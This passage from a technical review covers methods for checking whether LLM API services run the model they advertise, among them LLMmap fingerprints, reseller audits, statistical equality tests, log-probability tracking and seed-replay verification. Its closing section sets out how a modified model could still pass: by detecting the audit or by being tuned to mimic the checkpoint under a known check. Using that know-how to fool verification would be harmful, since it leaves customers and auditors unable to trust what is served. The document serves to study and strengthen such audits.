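### What LLMmap recognised in 2024

Pasquini and colleagues tested the network on applications whose settings hadn't appeared in training. An ordinary classifier with a fixed list of 42 models named the right one 95.3% of the time, and the Siamese version did so 91% of the time. When they left each model out of training in turn and enrolled it afterwards, the Siamese version's accuracy fell to 81%. This figure is the most relevant to an auditor who has to check new models.

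They call the Siamese version open-set because it needs no retraining when a new model is enrolled. But it always returns the nearest enrolled model, however distant, so these results are closed-set in the usual sense. When they tried to add a "none of these" answer, a single distance threshold proved unreliable because the typical smallest distance varied from model to model. They replaced the threshold with a second classifier that used six statistics of the distances to all enrolled models, such as their mean and variance. On ten new models, this classifier was 82% accurate at determining whether a model was enrolled, compared with 50% for guessing.

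LLMmap had trouble telling closely related models apart. Its fixed-list classifier did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. In another experiment, Pasquini and colleagues measured how far five modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lay from the original. The closest was the abliterated version, which no longer refuses harmful requests. Its answer about bombs changed, but most of its other answers stayed much the same. The farthest was a version trained on medical text, which still refused but now said that OpenAI had made it. A safety auditor would want the abliterated version to be farther from the original than the medical one.

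### Later tests on derived models

In September, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) reported a larger test in *Beyond QA Matching*, running the released LLMmap network on 34 open models. For 22 of them, public records listed the parent, the model that a developer had fine-tuned or quantized to make them. LLMmap ranked up to 19 candidate parents by distance and put the true parent first in 5 of the 22 cases and among the first three in 11. For true parents against models from other families, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70, so the unrelated model was closer in about 30% of such comparisons.

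An auditor wants the check to reject a fine-tuned version of the audited checkpoint anyway, but the check must also reject unrelated models, and a distance that so often places unrelated models closer than related ones gives little assurance that it will. The test put LLMmap at a disadvantage because its network had learned from models tuned for conversation, whereas many of the candidate parents were base models, which simply continue a text and may ignore a question.

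*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) benchmarked methods on 770 pairs of models. LLMmap's area under the curve was 0.67 overall, 0.85 when the original was an instruction-tuned model, and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, when it was a base model.

The paper's own method, Stemma, is much better at tracing lineage. It asks multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording don't matter. From 3,000 exam questions, it picks 40 that the original model answers wrongly and confidently, choosing the same answer however the options are ordered. It prefers questions that an unrelated model answers differently. Teachers use similar evidence to catch copying, since a shared unusual mistake is more suspicious than a shared correct answer. The score is the share of the original's choices that the suspect repeats. Stemma's area under the curve was 0.967, and at a threshold that accepted 1% of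 unrelated pairs, it recognised 87.8% of related pairs.

Like the lineage methods that compare weights, Stemma counts fine-tuned, merged and quantized descendants as matches. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B repeated 39 of the base model's 40 choices.

Zeng and colleagues also propose a lineage method, which needs the probabilities of the options as well as the answers. It found all 22 parents by measuring how those probabilities shift after small edits to a question, such as an added space. In control experiments with 25 randomly chosen questions, the method ranked the wrong model first for about four of the 22, even though the area under the curve for parents against other families averaged 0.98. A high average can miss such errors because separating families is much easier than separating close relatives.

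### An audit of 24 reseller endpoints

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive use of LLMmap on real services in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without a documented link to the developer, often in countries that the developer doesn't serve. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the services, labelled A, E and H, on eight models each, 24 endpoints in total.

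They added recent models to LLMmap's database and failed an endpoint if its nearest template belonged to a model other than the claimed one. If the template matched the claimed model, they flagged the endpoint when its distance exceeded 1.25 times the distance measured for the developer's own API. In the table, a model name means LLMmap matched the endpoint to that model instead of the claimed one, and the numbers in brackets are distances.

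| Claimed model | Official API's distance | Cutoff (1.25 times) | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.01 | 25.0 | GPT-4o | Pass (19.2) | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | 13.14 | 16.4 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Pass (16.2) |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.57 | 18.2 | Too far (18.6) | Pass (16.0) | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 17.54 | 21.9 | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Pass (18.5) |
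| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.19 | 19.0 | Too far (19.8) | Pass (15.4) | Pass (17.5) |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 18.04 | 22.6 | Pass (18.0) | Pass (17.4) | Pass (17.7) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.83 | 14.8 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Too far (21.3) | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 17.04 | 21.3 | DeepSeek-Chat | Pass (21.2) | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, matched the wrong model, and another three, or 12.5%, were too far from the right one. Ten passed both rules.

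Zhang and colleagues needed a separate cutoff for each model because the genuine services were at different distances from their own templates, 20.01 for GPT-4o-mini and 11.83 for DeepSeek-Chat. A single cutoff that accepted both would also accept a supposed DeepSeek-Chat endpoint 69% farther from the DeepSeek-Chat template than the genuine service.

Multiplying by 1.25 ignores how much honest runs vary. The official GPT-5-mini had a standard deviation of 3.82, so its cutoff was less than one standard deviation above its average. If honest runs follow a bell curve, about one in six would exceed the cutoff. For GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 0.34, the cutoff was almost ten standard deviations above the average. These standard deviations are rough because each comes from only a few runs, but the same factor is clearly much stricter for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-5. An auditor could instead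 run the official API many times and set each model's cutoff to produce a chosen false rejection rate.

LLMmap identified the GPT-5 endpoints at resellers A and E as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but that identification may be wrong. The distances were 20.9 and 23.5, far more than the 13.1 between the genuine GPT-5 and its template. The endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have scored much lower. The resellers may have been serving a third model that wasn't in the database, in which case LLMmap returned the closest match it had. The evidence that these endpoints differ from the official GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they serve GLM-4-9B.

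### A correct match with much worse answers

LLMmap identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash, and E's and H's also met the distance rule. Yet on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the resellers answered about 37% correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official API. On a set of legal questions, they scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official API.

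Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers serve the genuine model but save money by switching off or shortening its reasoning. That would fit the evidence, since a question about who created the model takes little reasoning to answer, but only the resellers can confirm it. If the explanation is right, LLMmap correctly identified the checkpoint but did not detect a change that made the instance useless for medical questions.

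In a regression across all 24 endpoints that controlled for distance, price and whether the model was a reasoning model, endpoints with the wrong name lost only 0.2 points more accuracy than the others. Leaving out the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints raised the difference to 7.7 points.

A cheap substitute can also nearly match the real model on one benchmark and fall well behind on another. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, which LLMmap had identified as the model behind reseller H's GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. On AIME, they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. An auditor needs both the fingerprint and demanding tests of ability, because each can miss substitutions that the other detects.

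### How often a flag is right

Nobody outside the resellers knows which models they served, so Zhang and colleagues measured error rates on six endpoints of their own. Three were correctly labeled as GPT-5, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The other three had the same labels but ran GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat. LLMmap wrongly flagged the correctly labeled endpoints in 3% of trials and wrongly accepted the substitutes in 5%.

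These rates would probably be worse in other cases. The test had many trials but only three impostors, which Zhang and colleagues chose to imitate substitutions that LLMmap had already reported at the resellers. None of the three impostors was a fine-tuned or quantized copy of the claimed model.

Even if the rates held everywhere, most flags could be wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 endpoints and 1% of them, or 100, serve a substitute. The check flags 95 of those. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 endpoints that serve the audited checkpoint, or 297. About one in four flags is then correct (95 of 392).

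In general, if s is the share of endpoints with a substitute, w is the power of the test and r is its false rejection rate, the share of flags that are correct is

s·w / (s·w + (1 − s)·r)

With w = 0.95 and r = 0.03, this is 24% for s = 1% and 97% for s = 50%. A flag is therefore stronger evidence of substitution in a market where substitutes are more common. In the shadow market, LLMmap matched 11 of 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. If the measured error rates applied there, about 47% of the endpoints would be substitutes and more than 95% of the flags would be correct.

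A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Repeating the test on the 392 flagged endpoints in the example would then flag about 90 substitutes and 9 genuine endpoints, so 91% of the endpoints flagged twice would be substitutes. But a genuine endpoint with an unusual system prompt might fail both times for the same reason, and repeating the test would then only make a false accusation look more convincing.

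A pass is just as easy to misread. Only five of the 9,608 endpoints that pass in this example serve a substitute, or about 1 in 1,900, but that rate is low mostly because the example assumes substitution is rare. An auditor who flagged no endpoints would still be right about 99% of them.

### Can text embeddings detect quantization?

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested embeddings on a smaller change. They made two quantized versions, both storing weights in 8 bits, of each of four models with between 7 and 72 billion weights. They collected ordinary chat answers, 10,000 per version for training and 1,000 for testing. For each of the eight pairs of original and quantized model, they trained classifiers with four text-embedding models (BERT, T5, GPT-2 and LLM2Vec) to tell which version had written an answer.

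All 32 classifiers scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing scores 50%. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier scored about 98% at telling different models apart and about 80% at telling larger from smaller models of one series. So embeddings of ordinary answers can be used to detect a swap to an unrelated model well, a swap to a smaller model of the same series less well, and quantization to 8 bits apparently not at all.

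A likely reason is that light quantization changes each token's probability only a little. The quantized model's answers keep the same subject and style, which are mainly what a text embedding captures. LLMmap may have the same limitation, since its first step is a fixed text embedding, E5, and training the later layers can't recover information that E5 has discarded. LLMmap's eight unusual questions could still bring out differences that don't appear in ordinary chat.

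The experiment doesn't rule out a very faint signal. With 2,000 test answers per pair, chance moves a score by about 1.1 points, so a true accuracy of 51% could easily go unnoticed. If a classifier were right on 51% of single answers, a majority vote over 10,000 independent answers would be right about 98% of the time. An auditor trying to detect quantization therefore has to pool many answers or ask questions that are more sensitive to it.

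### Questions designed to expose small changes

FLIPS, which Richardeau and colleagues designed for regulators, takes the second approach. It asks the model for a random sequence of 500 symbols, where each symbol is one of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at choosing randomly. The models generally gave the two words probabilities within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, they clearly preferred one word, and that preference depended on the model's weights, system prompt and other settings.

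FLIPS then replaces the two words with 0 and 1 and computes 57 statistics of the sequence, such as how often the symbol changes and how long the longest run is. More than half come from NIST's test suite for random number generators. For each sequence, a classifier built from many small decision trees estimates the probability of every enrolled instance, and FLIPS adds the logarithms of these estimates across all the sequences. It first chooses the underlying model, then one of that model's instances. Unlike LLMmap, it uses no text embedding and no Siamese network.

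The test covered 237 instances of 25 open models. Each model was tested at four temperatures and with four system prompts, and some were also tested in quantized or abliterated versions. FLIPS identified the exact instance 60.1% of the time with 8 sequences from the service being checked, 76.6% with 32, and 82.6% with 64.

For comparison, Richardeau and colleagues retrained LLMmap on the same instances, with each one as a separate identity. It never scored above 33.4%. A program that always identified the underlying model and then guessed among its instances would score about 11%, so LLMmap had learned only a little about the settings. The comparison somewhat favours FLIPS, which had up to 300 training sequences per instance, while LLMmap had 40 sets of answers. Still, the result suggests an auditor can't make LLMmap sensitive to small changes just by relabelling its training pairs. The questions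 and the text embedding probably have to change as well.

FLIPS found some changes much harder to recognise than others:

| Instance | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 71.5% |
| Quantized to 4 bits, temperature 1.0 | 86.6% |
| Quantized to 8 bits, temperature 1.0 | 60.7% |
| System prompt that makes the model more harmful | 86.2% |
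| System prompt that gives it a liberal persona | 55.0% |
| Abliterated | 75.4% |

The 8-bit figure is far from perfect, but it shows that 8-bit quantization leaves a trace that the classifiers in Cai and colleagues' experiment did not detect. The result for abliterated models is also encouraging, because LLMmap usually classifies them as the originals.

An earlier version of the FLIPS paper reported 96.2% accuracy with only 8 sequences, but a data leak had inflated this figure. Some of the randomness tests return no value for certain sequences, and the program filled each gap with the average for that instance, calculated from the training and test data together. Each instance therefore had its own filler value, which the classifier learned to recognise. Only 2% to 3% of the values were missing, but most sequences had at least one gap. Without the leak, the original method scored 24.6%.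 Richardeau and colleagues corrected the error after other researchers reported it, then improved the method to reach the present figures.

### Instances that nobody has enrolled

All these accuracy figures assume that the instance is in the database. To test what happens when it isn't, Richardeau and colleagues withheld 23 of the 237 instances and tested whether FLIPS would label them "unseen". Like a regulator, they had to set the threshold for that label without using the withheld instances, so they held out enrolled instances in turn and chose the threshold that flagged half of them.

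FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from new instances as new, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 samples, roughly 96 would come from new instances. FLIPS would flag about 39 of them, along with about 133 samples from enrolled instances. Its flags were correct more than twice as often as random flags would be, but it attributed 59% of the new samples to enrolled instances. A certifier would falsely accept any of these samples attributed to the instance the provider claimed.

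FLIPS could often mistake a modified service for the audited one. For 91% of the samples from new instances, the closest enrolled instance it found differed from the true one in a single respect, such as the system prompt or the quantization. When Richardeau and colleagues made every new instance differ from all the enrolled ones in at least two respects, the area under the curve for detecting new instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85. A provider that quantizes the audited checkpoint or rewrites its system prompt changes only one thing, so its service is among the instances that are harder to detect as new.

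## Do statistical tests against the reference model detect smaller changes?

An auditor who can still run the audited checkpoint can send the same prompts to it and to the deployed service, then test whether one model could plausibly have written both sets of answers, without relying on a stored fingerprint. These tests detect smaller changes than LLMmap does. The size of the smallest change they can detect depends mainly on what the provider reveals besides text.

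The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the service is running the audited checkpoint. The auditor flags the service when the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%. This level sets the false rejection rate but not the false acceptance rate.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only the text of the answers. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

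MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the checkpoint to one prompt, z and z′ are two from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose the prompt asks for a coin toss, and the checkpoint answers "heads" 50% of the time while the service answers "heads" 80% of the time. Two answers from the checkpoint agree with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2·0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the service were running the checkpoint. To get a p-value, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random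 groups differ at least as much as the original ones.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia as prompts and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The median power against quantized and watermarked copies of five models was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass through them, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor therefore doesn't have to guess what a provider trained the model on.

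The Hamming kernel can miss changes in which words occur together, because it compares each position separately. Suppose the checkpoint answers "red car" or "blue sky" with equal probability, and the service answers "red sky" or "blue car" with equal probability. Two answers share one word on average, whether they come from the same source or different ones, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 even though the checkpoint and the service never give the same answer.

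In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and they flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were farther from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. That doesn't mean Perplexity was serving another model. Its answers were less varied than the original's, and a lower temperature would have that effect. Together.ai, which disclosed that it used quantization, passed every test. (Liang co-founded the company, as the paper discloses.)

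A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which the MMD detects poorly. If a substitute writes a share ρ of the answers, the MMD is ρ² times its value for full substitution, so at 20% substitution it is only 4% of that value. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies and found that the test's power at 20% substitution was about 5%, no better than flagging services at random. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when the quantized copy wrote every answer.

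### Ranking each answer

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* introduced the rank-based uniformity test. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary user prompts and collects one answer to each. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers from the checkpoint. The auditor then uses the checkpoint to score all the answers by how unexpected their tokens are. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token to which the checkpoint assigns the highest probability.

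The auditor ranks the service's answer by score among the 100 reference answers. If 40 reference answers have lower scores and 10 tie with it, the test picks a random position between 0.40 and 0.50. If the service runs the checkpoint, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If a substitute tends to choose words to which the checkpoint assigns low probability, the positions cluster near 1.

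The paper compares tests by their average power as the substituted share rises from 0 to 100%. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test averaged 39% to 64% and the MMD test 21% to 63%. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the rank test averaged about 5%, the same as its false rejection rate, so it did no better than chance. Its average power was 86% to 90% when the model had a hidden system prompt with instructions to ignore its safety training.

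A test that compares strings can reject a service because of a trivial difference in its output. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's service for Mistral-7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. The rank test had flagged the service in only 19% of trials.

### Allowing for honest settings

Both tests compare the service with a single way of running the checkpoint, but honest providers choose different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without documenting them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to tolerate such choices and still notice when another model writes a small share of the answers. Their method, published in October, has three steps:

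1. Score how surprising each answer is to the checkpoint.
2. Find the single temperature that best explains the whole batch, to absorb differences that affect every answer.
3. Count the answers that remain very surprising, and flag the service if there are too many.

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the checkpoint gives it. For a whole answer, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

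where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal to expect at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the checkpoint gives one token 80% and another 20%. It would choose the less likely token about 6 times. An answer that contains it 13 times has z = 3.2, and the method counts any answer above 3.

To set the limit on this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits by running the checkpoint under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might use. For each setting, they found the count that at most 5% of honest audits would exceed. They used the largest of these counts as the limit, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers. On 26 real endpoints that they classed as honest, the false rejection rate never exceeded 6.9%. If the simulated settings had not included repetition penalties, the method would have wrongly flagged the endpoint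 of Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits.

The table gives the power with 200 answers for some of the substitutes. The claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B in the first five rows and Gemma-4-31B in the last two. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
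| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | Long | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| The same | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The method almost never detected the previous release when it came from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, and doubling the number of answers didn't help. Mei and colleagues don't explain why. Another provider's copy of the same release was much easier to detect, so the method's power depends on how a provider serves the substitute as well as on which model it is.

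Under the same calibration, the rank and MMD tests had no power against 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, but the result makes sense because a threshold loose enough to accept every temperature an honest provider might use will also tolerate a few answers from another model. When they removed the temperature step from their own method, its power also fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length.

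The honest settings include 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the checkpoint, so quantization counts as legitimate by design. An auditor whose certificate covers numerical precision would have to exclude those copies from the honest settings and recalibrate.

### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

Small changes are easier to detect with prompts for which the model's two most probable first output tokens are almost exactly tied. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for such prompts, which they call "border inputs".

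A model gives every token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If two tokens have a gap of g between their logits and the others are negligible, the higher one has probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

at temperature T. At an exact tie this is 50%. Suppose a tiny change in the weights opens a gap of 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability rises to 50.2%, which would take a huge number of answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. When one token is clearly ahead, low temperature has the opposite effect, because the model gives the same answer before and after the change.

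The auditor can find these prompts without the weights by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping the ones that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tried. The method then costs about a thirtieth as much as other tests that use only answers, and it is about as accurate as one that uses log-probabilities.

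The method compares a service with its own earlier behavior, so the auditor would have to take the first measurement during the audit, as with Bruckner's fingerprint. A change of chip or serving software can also break a near-tie, so an alarm doesn't prove that the weights changed.

### What log-probabilities add

An auditor learns much more from a token's log-probability than from the sampled token alone, because it shows how close the choice was. Not all providers return log-probabilities, however. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, three others for the top five, and two for only the chosen token. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, later tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to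 many providers, and found that 23% returned log-probabilities.

The test is very cheap because each query contains only the letter "x" and generates one token. Repeating the query averages out the noise in the log-probabilities. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the tokens' mean log-probabilities in the reference and in the service. For example, if two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in the reference and −0.53 and −1.15 in the service, the statistic is (0.03 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04. Random reshuffling then gives a p-value, as in model equality testing.

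Chauvin and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity on 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small models. With 10 requests to each of the two models being compared, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The MMD test performed comparably only when half the weights were removed. Over all the versions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

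Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. One LoRA step changed a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps changed it about as much as one ordinary step. Fine-tuning meant to change a model's behaviour is usually much heavier than this. When models were trained with LoRA on 500 harmful examples at a learning rate 100 times as high, the rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data, using only the models' answers.

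Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three in open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, only the text of the tokens had changed and not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial update to the software that splits text into tokens.

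This monitoring compares each service with its own recent past, so steady differences in hardware cancel out. They don't cancel out when an auditor compares the service with a checkpoint running on the auditor's own machines. Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities from the same weights differed between two kinds of chip and between two serving programs. The most sensitive test is therefore also the most likely to flag an honest provider that uses different hardware or serving software, unless the auditor first measures how much these differences shift the log-probabilities.

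### When the provider cooperates

Much of the difficulty so far comes from random sampling. If the provider shares the seed of its random number generator, the auditor can repeat the random choices and check individual tokens. Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, works this way.

Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the token with the largest total. Suppose "tea" has a logit of 2.0 and "coffee" has 1.5, and the seed produces 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the checkpoint picks "coffee". A quantized copy with logits of 2.2 and 1.3 would get 2.3 and 2.1 and pick "tea". The auditor replays the step with the checkpoint and finds that "tea" falls 0.2 short of "coffee". Token-DiFR caps extreme shortfalls and averages them over many tokens. When the provider is honest, rounding noise seldom changes the choice,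 and more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models in the study, from 300 tokens with an area under the curve above 0.999. When only thresholds with a false rejection rate below 1% were counted, the area was 0.977 (0.5 is chance), and it reached 1.000 with 1,000 tokens. The method needed several thousand tokens to detect a smaller change, 8-bit storage of the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. It detected a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest examples came from matching equipment, but failed to do so even with 10,000 tokens when they came from different kinds of chip.

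Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens but more cooperation from the provider. For each token, the provider records the model's activations, a vector of several thousand numbers, and multiplies the vector by a random matrix that both sides know. This compresses the vector to perhaps 8 or 32 numbers while roughly preserving distances between vectors. The auditor does the same with the checkpoint and measures the straight-line distance between the two results. Like a Siamese network, this method applies one function to two inputs, but the function isn't trained.

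Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an area under the curve of 0.9997, or 0.985 when restricted to false rejection rates below 1%. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. But compressed activations can't show that the provider sampled the text properly, because it could compute them afterwards for text from another source. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using both methods where the stakes are high.

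### Why one threshold for every model missed quantization

TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and compares them in a similar way. It uses one threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues report that this threshold fails to detect quantization. It fails because honest noise varies between models and serving programs.

Llama-3.1-8B's Token-DiFR score averaged close to zero on every honest setup and 0.04 when the model was quantized to 4 bits, so a threshold of 0.02 would separate the two. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 0.06 when an honest provider ran it on Hugging Face's software, higher than the 0.05 it scored after 4-bit quantization on the usual software. A single threshold high enough to accept that honest setup would also accept the 4-bit copies of all three models.

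When the researchers fitted a separate detector for each model, the activations TOPLOC measures revealed 4-bit quantization within a few tokens, so the measurements were not the problem. Activation-DiFR still needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face setup out of the honest pool in their main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B because its scores were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, a change they wanted to flag. For practical use, they suggest a simpler approach of choosing a small change to tolerate, such as an 8-bit cache, measuring the scores it produces, and flagging any larger scores.

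They tried a version of this without the providers' help. At temperature 0 there is no random choice to replay, so anyone with the weights can run the check. In November 2025, they sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services for Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit model and the same model with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its score was close to that of one. Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores, probably in part because both used an older prompt format.

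### Why passing the test doesn't prove equality

A service can pass a test of equality because it runs the audited checkpoint or because the test was too weak to detect that it doesn't. API-TAIL had 33% power against one 10% substitution, so a provider who made that substitution would pass about two audits in three. Such a provider would pass even more often if the auditor asked fewer questions.

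Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* says its tests "correctly confirm[ed] behavioral equivalence" because they rarely flagged the same model running on two kinds of chip. In the same table, Nebius's service for Gemma-2-9B counts as showing no significant difference because the tests flagged it in fewer than half of the trials. But the MMD test flagged it in 43% of trials, compared with 8% for the honest copy on another chip. That looks more like a real difference that the test often missed.

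An equivalence test requires evidence that the models match. The auditor first states a tolerance, the largest difference the certificate allows. The null hypothesis is that the service differs from the reference model by at least that much, and the service passes only if the data rule this out. The significance level therefore limits false acceptances. At a 5% level, a service outside the tolerance passes at most 5% of the time.

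Suppose the audited checkpoint refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the auditor will tolerate a difference of 2 percentage points either way. The service passes the equivalence test if the 90% confidence interval for its refusal rate lies entirely between 93% and 97%. (This is the same as running a 5% test against each limit.)

| Result | 94 refusals in 100 requests | 9,450 refusals in 10,000 requests |
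|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence interval | 90.1% to 97.9% | 94.1% to 94.9% |
| Ordinary test of equality | Pass | Flag |
| Equivalence test | Not certified | Certified |

With 100 requests, there is too little evidence to detect a difference or establish equivalence, so the service passes the ordinary test but the equivalence test does not certify it. With 10,000, the ordinary test detects a half-point difference that the auditor had already decided to tolerate. Certifying an exact copy with 80% probability would take about 1,000 requests, or about 4,000 if the tolerance were halved to 1 point.

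It is hard to choose a meaningful tolerance. A refusal rate is easy to interpret but covers only one behaviour. The MMD covers whole answers but is a poor guide to quality. Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming tasks, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far services differed in accuracy. A service could therefore stay within a limit on the MMD even if it had become noticeably worse at programming.

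For partial substitution, the tolerance could be a share of answers, such as 5%. Passing an ordinary test can support the claim that the share is below 5% if the test has at least 95% power whenever another model writes 5% or more of the answers. With 400 answers, API-TAIL reached that power at a 5% share in only five of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length that Mei and colleagues tried. A pass would rule out substitution at that share only for those five combinations.

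The table below lists the methods by the access they need. The experiments used different models and error rates, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What the auditor gets from the provider | Smallest change it detected | Amount of data from the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers | Quantization or light fine-tuning, but often missed | 250 answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Answers | 4-bit quantization, but not 8-bit in two of three models | 100 answers |
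| API-TAIL | Answers | An unrelated model writing 5% of the answers, with 54% to 96% power | 200 answers |
| Border inputs | Answers at the lowest temperature | Small weight changes, with accuracy similar to log-probability tracking | Usually under 1,500 requests to find the prompts, then far fewer |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | 10 one-token answers |
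| Token-DiFR | Answers and the random seed | 4-bit quantization; an 8-bit cache | 300 tokens; several thousand |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | 4-bit quantization; an 8-bit cache | 2 tokens; about 16 |

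## How could a modified model still pass the check?

An equivalence test limits false acceptances only for the kind of request the auditor sends, and only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A modified model can therefore pass without any dishonesty if the auditor asks about the wrong things. It can also pass if the provider recognises the audit and behaves well during it, or if somebody has adjusted the model to resemble the audited checkpoint under a known check. Asking more questions helps with only some of these failures.

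### Many models share each fingerprint

A model's signature is far smaller than the model itself. LLMmap's signature has 384 numbers, while even a small language model has about 7 billion weights. If every number takes 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 6,144 possible signatures and 2 to the power of 112 billion possible weight files, so on average an enormous number of files must share each signature. The auditor also accepts every signature within the threshold distance, so even more files can pass.

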